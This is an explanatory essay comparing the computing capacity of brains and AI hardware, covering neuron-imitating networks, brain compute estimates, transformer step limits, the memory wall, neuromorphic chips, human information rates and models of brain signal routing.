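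Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, more than the number of neurons in a human brain. Matching the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take about 480 to 4,800 of these chips, and the largest data centres have far more. But a data centre has the same number of transistors whether it is running a language model or payroll software, so we can learn little from this comparison about what it can do.

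The number of parameters is more informative, but companies often keep it secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) estimated it from the obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, as it can the answer to a sum, so it has to store the fact, which takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, so Li could estimate a closed model's size from its score.

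Li's method is deliberately rough. Its 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 3 trillion parameters has a range of about 1 trillion to 9 trillion. It also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer some questions. Several closed models plausibly have more than 1.6 trillion parameters, but estimates that high extrapolate beyond the models used to fit the line. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, and Li found that the total number of parameters predicted a model's knowledge better than the number in use.

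| | Units | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | 139,255 neurons | About 50 million synapses |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | More than 200,000 cells of all kinds | About 523 million synapses |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 neurons among 57,000 cells | About 150 million synapses |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion neurons | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 208 billion transistors | Three terminals per transistor |
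| Largest model in Li's sample of 93 | Varies with the design | 1.6 trillion parameters |

The brain has roughly 60 to 600 times as many synapses as the largest model in that sample has parameters. A model with 5 trillion parameters would reduce the gap to between 20 and 200 times. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) cites evidence that about 90% of a cortical neuron's excitatory synapses have a nearly negligible effect on the cell body. Leaving those out would shrink the gap about tenfold, but they may be a reserve that learning can strengthen. A cortical neuron also connects to only about 10,000 of the roughly 100,000 axons within its reach, and it can exchange some of them for others. The brain can therefore learn which connections to make as well as how strong to make them.

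### How wiring grows with size

Two networks with equal numbers of connections can be arranged very differently. In one, each unit might connect only to its neighbours, while in the other many connections might cross the whole system. Around 1960 E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in the company's circuits that captures part of this difference. Engineers now call it Rent's rule:

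T = t × gᵖ

Here g is the number of logic gates in a block of the circuit, T is the number of wires that cross the block's edge, t is the average number of terminals per gate, and p, the Rent exponent, is between 0 and 1. With t = 4 and p = 0.6, about 250 wires cross the edge of a block of 1,000 gates, and about 16,000 cross the edge of a block of a million gates. The larger block has a thousand times as many gates but only about 63 times as many wires crossing its edge, because most of its connections stay inside.

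Geometry sets a baseline for the exponent p. If every gate on a flat chip connected only to its neighbours, the wires leaving a square block would all cross its edge, whose length grows with the square root of the number of gates, so p would be 0.5. In a solid block, the wires would cross the surface, whose area grows as the two-thirds power of the number of gates, so p would be about 0.67. An exponent above the baseline means that the system has more long connections, which need more wire than connections between neighbours.

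In 2010 Danielle Bassett and colleagues reported in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains and Computer Circuits* that a computer chip, the nervous system of *C. elegans* and the human brain all obeyed the rule. Each had a more complex pattern of connections than neighbour-to-neighbour wiring would produce in two or three dimensions. Their wiring was economical but not the shortest possible, which suggests that evolution and engineering both trade some extra wire for more useful connections. The rule's exponent for the human brain also accounted for how white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows with grey matter across mammals of different sizes.

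The human data do not establish that individual neurons follow the same rule, because they came from brain scans in which each unit was a region containing many millions of neurons. The exponent also describes only how wiring grows. The other constant, t, differs greatly between brains and chips, since a logic gate has a few terminals and a cortical neuron has thousands.

A trained network has no physical layout of its own. When every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer, doubling the number of units in a block doubles the connections leaving it. The exponent relating connections to units is therefore close to 1, which is higher than a chip with that many physical wires could easily support. The computer doesn't need a separate wire for each connection because it stores the connections as numbers and fetches them as needed.

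In the brain, the shape of the neurons affects the wiring. *Of mice and men* presents computer reconstructions of networks in layers 2 and 3 of mouse and human cortex. The human networks had more and larger groups of neurons that all connect with one another, even though human neurons are further apart. The difference came from the shape of the dendrites, which in human cells are denser around the cell body. The number and size of the neurons could not explain it.

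### Imitating a single neuron

Dendrites also affect what a neuron does with its inputs. To measure this, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a neuron and looked for the smallest one that could do so accurately (*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, 2021).

The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex and have long, branching dendrites. The researchers sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated cell and recorded its output for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond, using only the spikes that had recently arrived.

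Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond when the cell fired than in a random millisecond when it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The researchers first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. The layer 5 cell was much harder, and networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next failed to imitate it well. The first success was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each successive moment. It had seven layers of 128 units, used the previous 153 milliseconds of input, and scored 0.9911. After training 137 networks of various sizes on two versions of the cell, the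 researchers concluded that imitating the full version takes five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, ELSC, puts this at about 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons.

Most of this depth came from one kind of receptor. An NMDA receptor lets current through only if a neurotransmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. A synapse with these receptors therefore has a larger effect when its neighbours are active too. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, they set off an NMDA spike. According to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), this spike spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. It works somewhat like an AND gate because it depends on a combination of inputs.

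When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, with 43 milliseconds of input history. They had increased the input to keep the cell's average firing rate the same, so reduced firing alone did not explain the change. Dendritic branching also mattered, because synapses on one branch can interact without affecting those on other branches. For a single branch with nine synapses, four hidden units were enough.

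The paper describes the size of its networks as an upper bound, because it tested only two kinds of network and there might be a smaller one that training did not find. The seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biological simulation while predicting nearly the same spikes. The neuron is complicated compared with one artificial unit, but predicting its output did not require most of the detail in the simulation.

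### Human neurons and rat neurons

In July 2026 the same group published a comparison of human and rat neurons in *PNAS*. The preprint, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describes the method. The researchers took the shapes of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three from each of four parts of the cortex (layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6), and built a simulation of each. This time they kept the imitating network at three layers of 128 units and measured how badly it did. They converted its AUC into a "functional complexity index":

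FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. The two groups did not overlap, since the lowest human score is 0.3146 and the highest rat score is 0.2510 in the values that the researchers released with the trained networks (*FCI neuron TCNs*, Hugging Face).

The index makes a small difference in accuracy look large. By its formula, the human average corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994 and the rat average to about 0.997. On this measure, the network made about twice as many errors with human cells as with rat cells. The small difference still matters because the simulated cells fired only about once a second. A network that wrongly flagged half a percent of the silent milliseconds would predict about five false spikes for every real one.

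The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, explaining 74% of its variance across the 24 cells. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%, and the best set of four features reached 88%. The number of branches between forks explained only 29%. How often a dendrite divides therefore seems to matter less than how much room its branches have to work separately.

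Some of the fit behind these percentages is probably luck, because the researchers selected the best combinations from 58 features and had only 24 cells. They also report that 23 features explain the index completely, but 23 independent features and a constant can fit any 24 values exactly. The result for surface area is more convincing because it uses one feature and has a plausible mechanism.

Part of that mechanism may be the number of inputs. Each simulated cell had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse for every micrometre of dendrite, so the network had to model more inputs for a cell with longer dendrites. Human cells in layer 2/3 have an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. At the simulated density, that is about 23,000 synapses for a human cell and 11,000 for a rodent cell.

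Synapses contributed more to the difference between the species than the cells' shapes did. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but the gap was much smaller. Human synapses in the model let through more current and had NMDA receptors that responded more steeply to voltage. Changing one of these properties raised the index slightly, while changing both raised it significantly. The steeper response in humans is a somewhat uncertain input to the model, since Aizenbud and colleagues cite a 2022 study whose results conflict with it.

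The ranking does not seem to depend on using a three-layer network. It stayed nearly the same with two and seven layers, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a human cell was harder to imitate than a rat cell at every depth tried. But the simulated dendrites lacked the voltage-driven sodium and calcium channels that real dendrites have. The university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (Steigman, 2026), compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", although the researchers tested only rats. Without results from monkeys, whales or elephants, the study can't show that complex neurons are what sets people apart.

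### Whether a neuron that is hard to imitate computes more

Steigman explicitly states the main inference, that the harder a neuron is for the network to imitate, the more computing power it has. This requires a further assumption, because difficulty of imitation measures how complicated the relation between inputs and outputs is, and a complicated relation may not be useful. An encryption program, for example, is extremely hard for a network to imitate but would be useless for telling cats from dogs.

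The exact current through a transistor, for example, depends on temperature, leakage and the details of its manufacture, and chip designers' standard models of it have hundreds of parameters. A network trained to reproduce all this behaviour would need many units. But in a logic gate the transistor works as a switch, and engineers design the circuit so that the extra detail doesn't affect the result. Nobody would therefore multiply a computer's power by the number of units needed to imitate each of its transistors.

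The comparison with a transistor somewhat understates how much a neuron's complexity may matter. The imitating networks had to predict spikes, the main signals that other neurons receive, rather than every detail inside the cell. Chip designers also keep physical quirks out of a chip's computations, but nothing required evolution to do the same for neurons. If NMDA receptors helped an animal recognise something, natural selection could have favoured that use. The difficulty of imitating a neuron therefore shows that its complexity affects its output, but not whether the brain uses that complexity.

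*What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint, presents a method for training a simulated layer 5 rat neuron on particular tasks by adjusting the strength and position of its synapses. The trained neuron classified images and sounds far better than a simple threshold unit. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s among ten inputs is odd or even. A single threshold unit can't do this even with two inputs (the XOR problem). Removing the NMDA mechanisms or collapsing the dendrites markedly reduced the neuron's performance.

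This is the best evidence that the extra complexity can be useful. But the researchers trained the neuron by passing errors back through an artificial network that imitated it, and a living neuron has no such copy to learn from. The experiment shows what a neuron could compute with well-chosen synapses, but it doesn't show that the brain finds them.

Experiments on living neurons provide some support. In one described in Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected*, French researchers used lasers to release a neurotransmitter at chosen points on isolated neurons. Some inputs represented shapes and others colours, and the neurons solved a task about combinations of the two that a single threshold unit cannot solve. A study published in *Science* in July 2026 found that, in mice running through virtual environments, some dendrites began to represent a new place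 before the cell body did. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* reports this as the first direct evidence in living animals that dendrites compute independently. In familiar surroundings, though, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's, so they did not always compute independently.

Beating a single threshold unit is a low standard, because the neuron has thousands of adjustable synapses and a much more complicated response. A fairer comparison would be with a small network that has the same number of adjustable strengths. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for artificial networks. It replaces ordinary units with "dendritic" ones, in which each branch sums its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total before the unit combines the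 branches. A layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs each has 64 weights, as does a layer of 4 dendritic units with 4 branches each and 4 inputs per branch.

Wu and colleagues tested the two designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a standard image-recognition network called ResNet-18. With equal numbers of weights, the two designs performed about equally well, as long as the dendritic version had at least a quarter as many units as the standard one. The results were similar with 85% of the weights removed, and with transformers and networks for speech. The dendritic version needed less communication because fewer units had to send outputs to the next layer, but the dendrites did not noticeably increase what the network could learn.

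This result weakens the case for multiplying the brain's synapse count by the complexity of its neurons. It doesn't eliminate that case, because Wu's branches lacked the NMDA receptors and the memory of the previous 150 milliseconds that made the rat neuron hard to imitate. Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, found that a neuron with nonlinear dendrites generalised better than a perceptron, a simple threshold unit. This agrees with the other single-unit comparisons and is compatible with Wu's finding, which concerned whole networks with the same number of weights.

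Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in a neuron mainly changes the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the deep network that imitates it. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell, although some changes in the excitability of whole branches might also alter them. A neuron is therefore more like a deep network with most of its layers frozen than one that can learn any task its size would allow. In *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology*, Agrawal and Buice (2025) similarly place neurons between a threshold unit and a large deep network.

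### What this does to the brain's total

How much computation a machine needs to match the brain depends heavily on these assumptions. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the estimates in a 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive and by the number of arithmetic operations that each arrival requires:

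(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes a second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

The result varies by a factor of 10,000 even though it is based on a fairly simple treatment of the neuron. Basing the estimate on the networks that imitate neurons, instead of on individual synapses, gives a much higher figure. Hugging Face lists the three-layer networks from the *PNAS* study at 59 megabytes each, with 4 bytes per weight, so each has about 15 million weights. Each network uses every weight once per millisecond it predicts, which comes to about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications a second. For 86 billion neurons, the total is about 1.3 × 10²¹ multiplications a second. Carlsmith reached a similar figure from an early version of the 2021 study.

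An Nvidia B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The bottom of Carlsmith's range would take a small fraction of one chip, the top about 50 chips, and the networks that imitate neurons more than 600,000. The last number is too high even if cortical neurons are as complex as they seem, because it treats all 86 billion neurons as pyramidal cells, and the cerebellum's granule cells have only a few short dendrites. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex reduces the number of chips to about 120,000.

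Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that they would need more than 10²¹. He was estimating the computation needed to do those tasks, rather than to reproduce every spike. Wu's experiments support the lower part of the range for tasks such as recognising photographs, because networks with and without dendrites performed nearly equally well when they had the same number of weights. The experiments are less informative about tasks that depend on the timing of inputs, where NMDA receptors made the rat neuron hardest to imitate.

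## Parallel processing, sequential steps and the place of memory

Operations per second doesn't measure the order in which the operations have to happen. Some steps need the result of an earlier one, so extra processors can't make them start sooner. The familiar contrast between parallel brains and serial computers was roughly true of the machines of the 1950s. Today's AI runs on chips that do thousands of operations at once, and people do some of their thinking strictly one thing at a time.

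### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to rule out some theories of the mind (*Connectionist Models and Their Properties*). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, yet people can recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. With 5 milliseconds per step and half a second for the whole act, the brain has time for

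500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps in a row

AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must work differently, with a great many neurons active in each of those hundred steps. Bostrom gives about the same limit, but adds in the passage reproduced by AI Impacts that the true figure may be only a few dozen.

An experiment on vision supports the lower figure. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Because that includes the time taken to move, the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The signals for pictures with and without animals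 began to differ about 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, so the brain had already told them apart by then.

At 5 milliseconds a step, 150 milliseconds is enough for 30 steps. Simon Thorpe and Michel Imbert argued in 1989 that each stage of vision takes about 10 milliseconds, which would allow only 15. At that rate, a neuron has time for about one spike before the next stage must respond, and signals have little time to loop back. Practice doesn't seem to speed this up. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) found that people who had trained on a set of photographs for three weeks categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones.

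Artificial networks have since shown that so few steps can be enough. AlexNet, which made neural networks the standard method for recognising photographs in 2012, had eight layers with adjustable weights. But one neural step may correspond to several layers. The imitation experiments suggested that it takes five to eight layers to reproduce what a rat's cortical cell does. If the same is true of other neurons, 30 neural steps could correspond to as many as 240 layers.

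The argument also applies only to brief acts. At 200 steps a second, a person who thinks for an hour has time for 720,000 steps, provided the brain can keep the intermediate results.

### Signal speed and the size of a brain

Bostrom's limit of 10 milliseconds for a message and its reply restricts a brain to a ball 0.6 metres across if nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same limit allows a ball 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is about a third of that volume, which would be consistent with signals travelling at 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre.

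This calculation gives both systems the same 10 milliseconds, but a 2 GHz processor completes 20 million cycles in that time. If the parts of a planet-sized computer had to exchange data at every step, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle, whereas the fastest nerve signal travels 60 centimetres in one 5-millisecond neural step. A computer whose furthest parts must communicate on every cycle therefore has to be smaller than a brain whose furthest parts must communicate at every neural step. Great size helps only with work that can be divided into parts that seldom need to communicate.

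The figure of 120 metres a second is also too high for much of the brain, because only the thickest nerve fibres carry signals that fast. Many of the long fibres in the cortex carry spikes at 5 to 10 metres a second. A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, so a signal at those speeds takes 17 to 34 milliseconds to travel from front to back, and a reply takes as long again. Most pairs of distant brain regions therefore can't exchange signals fast enough to meet Bostrom's 10-millisecond condition.

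Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that several of the brain's regular waves of activity keep similar frequencies across mammals, although brain volume varies several thousandfold and the longer distances in larger brains might be expected to slow them. György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer have suggested that a small number of thick, fast axons make up for the extra distance. Buzsáki later proposed that muscles determine the timing, because their proteins are much the same in all mammals and commands have to reach them within similar periods. If he is right, the brain's timing is partly an adaptation to its body, and a machine without muscles need not share it.

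### How a GPU divides the work

Suppose a layer of an artificial network has 4,096 units, each with 4,096 inputs. Running it once takes nearly 17 million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. A GPU splits the layer's output into blocks and gives each block to one of the small processors on the chip. Inside each processor, groups of 32 threads carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108 of these processors, with 6,912 basic arithmetic units in total.

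Each unit's 4,096 products must then be added up, which can also be done largely in parallel. The chip can add the products in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which takes 12 rounds instead of 4,095 additions in a row. The next layer can't start until it has these results. A neural network on a GPU therefore works the way Feldman and Ballard thought the brain must, doing a great deal of work in each of a few steps. The GPU still has far fewer arithmetic circuits than the network has connections, so each circuit has to handle thousands of connections in turn, whereas in a brain every synapse is a separate device.

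### The step limit of transformers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A transformer can process all the tokens of a question at once, which suits a GPU well, while older language networks had to go through the text one word at a time. The tradeoff is that a standard transformer has a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, set by its number of layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 96 layers and used all of them for every token, no matter how hard the token was to predict.

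In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, because of this limit, a transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the question is. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the question. For example, suppose someone has five cups on a table and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Following the instructions one by one is easy, but most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can find the final order for lists of every length.

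The model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate results, in this case the order of the cups after each instruction. This text becomes part of its input, so each new token needs only a little more work. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, writing them adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the arrangements of five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way.

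These theorems concern questions of unlimited length, so a model with many layers may still track a short list of moves without writing anything. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The intermediate work doesn't have to be in words, either. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites models that reason in images or internal numbers and do better on several tasks than models that write out their reasoning.

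People get beyond the hundred-step limit in a similar way, by holding an intermediate result in mind or on paper and continuing from it. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second passes through 10,000 layers a second in sequence, about 50 times the brain's 200 steps a second. This is an advantage in long chains of reasoning, though far smaller than the factor of 10 million between a neuron's firing rate and a processor's clock speed. The clock would allow many more layers a second, but fetching the weights from memory causes most of the delay.

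### The memory wall

To produce one token, a model needs the weights of every layer. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 140 gigabytes, on an Nvidia B200, whose memory can deliver about 8 trillion bytes a second. If every weight takes part in every token:

Reading the weights: 140 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (8 × 10¹² bytes/s) = 17.5 milliseconds

Doing the arithmetic: 140 × 10⁹ operations ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ operations/s) = 0.07 milliseconds

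The second line counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The chip spends 250 times as long fetching the weights as using them, and can write about 57 tokens a second. Companies avoid most of this waste by answering many users together, so that the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This raises total output but doesn't make any one chain of reasoning faster. Spreading the weights over several chips does speed up a single chain, since the chips can read their shares at the same time, but they then have to exchange results between layers.

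Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic and memory speed the memory wall. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues estimated how fast each part of the hardware had improved over 20 years:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 times | About 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | About 100 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | About 30 times |

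Brain simulations run into the same problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than processing power. A rough calculation for a human brain supports this. At 2 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, storing the synapse strengths alone would take 200 terabytes, which is the memory of about a thousand B200s. Performing the brain's computation, even at the top of Carlsmith's main range, would take only about 50 of these chips.

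### Chips that compute where they store

A synapse avoids this traffic because it both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. Mapping Ignorance's *Neuromorphic computing rethinks how computing should work* (2026) describes neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips, which copy parts of this arrangement by bringing memory and processing closer together. Many of their circuits work only when a signal arrives. The largest such system that Intel had announced by 2024, Hala Point, could hold up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, about one synapse for every 800 in a human brain.

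Some chips go further and use the memory itself to do the arithmetic. In one common design, wires cross in a grid with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. How easily a resistor passes current, its conductance, stands for a weight, and the voltage on a row stands for an input. The current through each resistor is voltage times conductance, and the currents that flow into the same column add up:

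I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

With inputs of 0.5 and 1.0 and weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the current is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A negative weight needs a second resistor, whose current the circuit subtracts. All the columns produce their totals at once, so the grid performs all of a layer's multiplications and additions in one step, without moving any weights. But the currents are noisy and the resistors drift over time. Converting the results to digital form also uses some of the energy the design saves.

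A digital chip can gain much of the benefit by placing ordinary memory beside its arithmetic circuits. IBM's NorthPole, presented in 2023, works this way. In 2024, IBM researchers reported running a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 of these chips at less than a millisecond per token. But each chip holds only about 200 megabytes, so the 70-billion-parameter model above would need about 700 of them at 16 bits per weight.

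In July 2026 a team led by Yang Yuchao published results in *Science* for a chip that computes inside memory. The chip reconstructed the folded surfaces of the brain's grey and white matter as three-dimensional meshes, which could help surgeons navigate during an operation. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that it was up to 478 times faster than an A100. Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026) reports the team's full range, 50 to 478 times, and a reconstruction time of less than half a second.

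This task suits the chip unusually well. The program works through an equation in many small steps, each of which depends on the last, so a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units are of limited help and data has to travel to and from memory repeatedly. The new chip runs at only 50 MHz, far slower than a GPU, but it still finished faster because it avoided much of that movement. It was also about 4 to 36 times faster on calculations of this kind than specialised chips, which are a closer comparison than a general-purpose GPU. The result is good evidence that the location of memory can matter more than clock speed, but it doesn't measure thinking or how fast the chip would run a language model.

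### Ten bits a second

The brain does not separate memory from processing, and it takes in information from millions of receptors at once. Yet Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people act, perceive and remember at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits is the information in a choice among 1,024.

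Their first example is a very good typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, with five characters to a word. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. When the characters are random, typists slow down sharply. Slow fingers might seem to explain the low rate, but it is much the same when people only have to take something in:

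| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a list of 1s and 0s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so inspecting one counts as 65 bits. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Markus Meister cites the match between perception and movement as his reason for thinking that neither the fingers nor the voice is the bottleneck.

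Some measurements are higher. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about 5 to 20 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech. Much of the difference depends on how much predictability researchers remove. Speech carries about 39 bits a second when they count its sounds and about 13 when they count its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

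Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, at about 270 bits a second, and that of the 6 million cones in one eye at 1.6 billion. They conclude that the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. Some of this gap arises because the figure for the eye is a raw capacity, while the figure for typing leaves out whatever a reader could have predicted. High-definition video, compressed to remove much of what is predictable or invisible to viewers, needs about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024). Using that figure for the input would reduce the ratio to about 500,000, which still needs explaining.

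Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in the same article that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a trip. He expected a far higher rate with those included, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and his colleague Pruszynski later published this objection and added that controlling movement involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. This is plausible, since the cerebellum alone has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons.

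Jiang notes that when someone turns one face of a cube, the measure counts only the choice of turn. It leaves out the grip, the muscle tension and the corrections by touch, although the nervous system has to compute them. Jiang also thinks it is an open question whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the brain than behaviour can reveal.

The rate is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the brain does. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, but may have considered hundreds of positions. Measured the same way as the typist, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces 400 bits a second. That is 40 times the typist's rate, but it doesn't measure the quality of the text.

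The estimate is more useful as evidence that deliberate thought is serial. People who face two tasks at once have to delay the second, and even grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another. Computers can examine many lines at once by running copies of a model in parallel. The usual contrast between parallel brains and serial computers is therefore nearly reversed for conscious reasoning.

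Nobody knows why a brain with so many parallel parts pursues one thought at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that this may have begun with early animals, which could move in only one direction at once. Meister has also proposed that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, may need about a billion neurons to handle so few bits because much of its circuitry switches between different sets of bits every few hundred milliseconds. For example, a driver who looks from the road to a mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits each time.

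## How signals find their way over many pathways

When a driver glances from the road to the mirror, the brain has to redirect signals within a fraction of a second. New connections take far longer to grow, so it has to use the ones it already has. These can't link every pair of neurons directly. Daniel Graham's *Nine insights from internet engineering that help us understand brain network communication* (2023) cites an estimate that a human brain wired that way would need a head 20 kilometres wide. Most signals therefore pass through other neurons on the way, and usually have many possible routes.

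### Four models on a small network

Neuroscientists usually study these routes on a map whose nodes are brain regions and whose links are bundles of axons. A communication model adds a rule for how signals move through it.

A small example network has six regions and seven links. The source, S, links to A and to a hub, H. The hub also links to B, to C and to the target, T. A links to B, and B links to T. C is a dead end. In this example, H is 6 centimetres from T, A is 5 and B is 2.

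In the shortest-path model, all traffic from S to T takes the route with the fewest links, S–H–T, so A and B carry none of it.

In a random walk, the simplest form of diffusion, each region passes the signal to one of its neighbours, chosen with equal probability. S passes the signal to H half the time, and H passes it to T a quarter of the time, so the chance of following the shortest path by accident is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Otherwise the signal may go to C, return to S or pass through A and B. The expected number of steps to T from any region is 1 plus the average of the expected numbers from its neighbours. Solving these equations shows that the signal takes 8.1 steps on average to get from S to T.

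Navigation is between these extremes. The signal always moves to the neighbour physically nearest to the target. From S, that neighbour is A, not the hub, so the signal takes the route S–A–B–T.

In a broadcast, each region passes the signal to all its neighbours at once. A measure called communicability adds up every possible route, giving a route of n steps a weight of 1/n!, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n, so longer routes contribute less. In the measure's simplest form, the two-step route S–H–T contributes 1/2, and the three-step routes S–A–B–T and S–H–B–T contribute 1/6 each.

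| Model | Route from S to T | Steps | Information a region needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | S–H–T | 2 | A map of the whole network |
| Navigation | S–A–B–T | 3 | The positions of its neighbours and the target |
| Random walk | Varies | 8.1 on average | None |
| Broadcast | All routes at once | 2 for the first arrival | None |

Extra links at the hub help distinguish the models. If H gains four more dead ends, the shortest path stays the same, but the chance that a random walk follows it falls from 1/8 to 1/16. Researchers call the negative base-2 logarithm of this chance "search information". Here it rises from 3 bits to 4.

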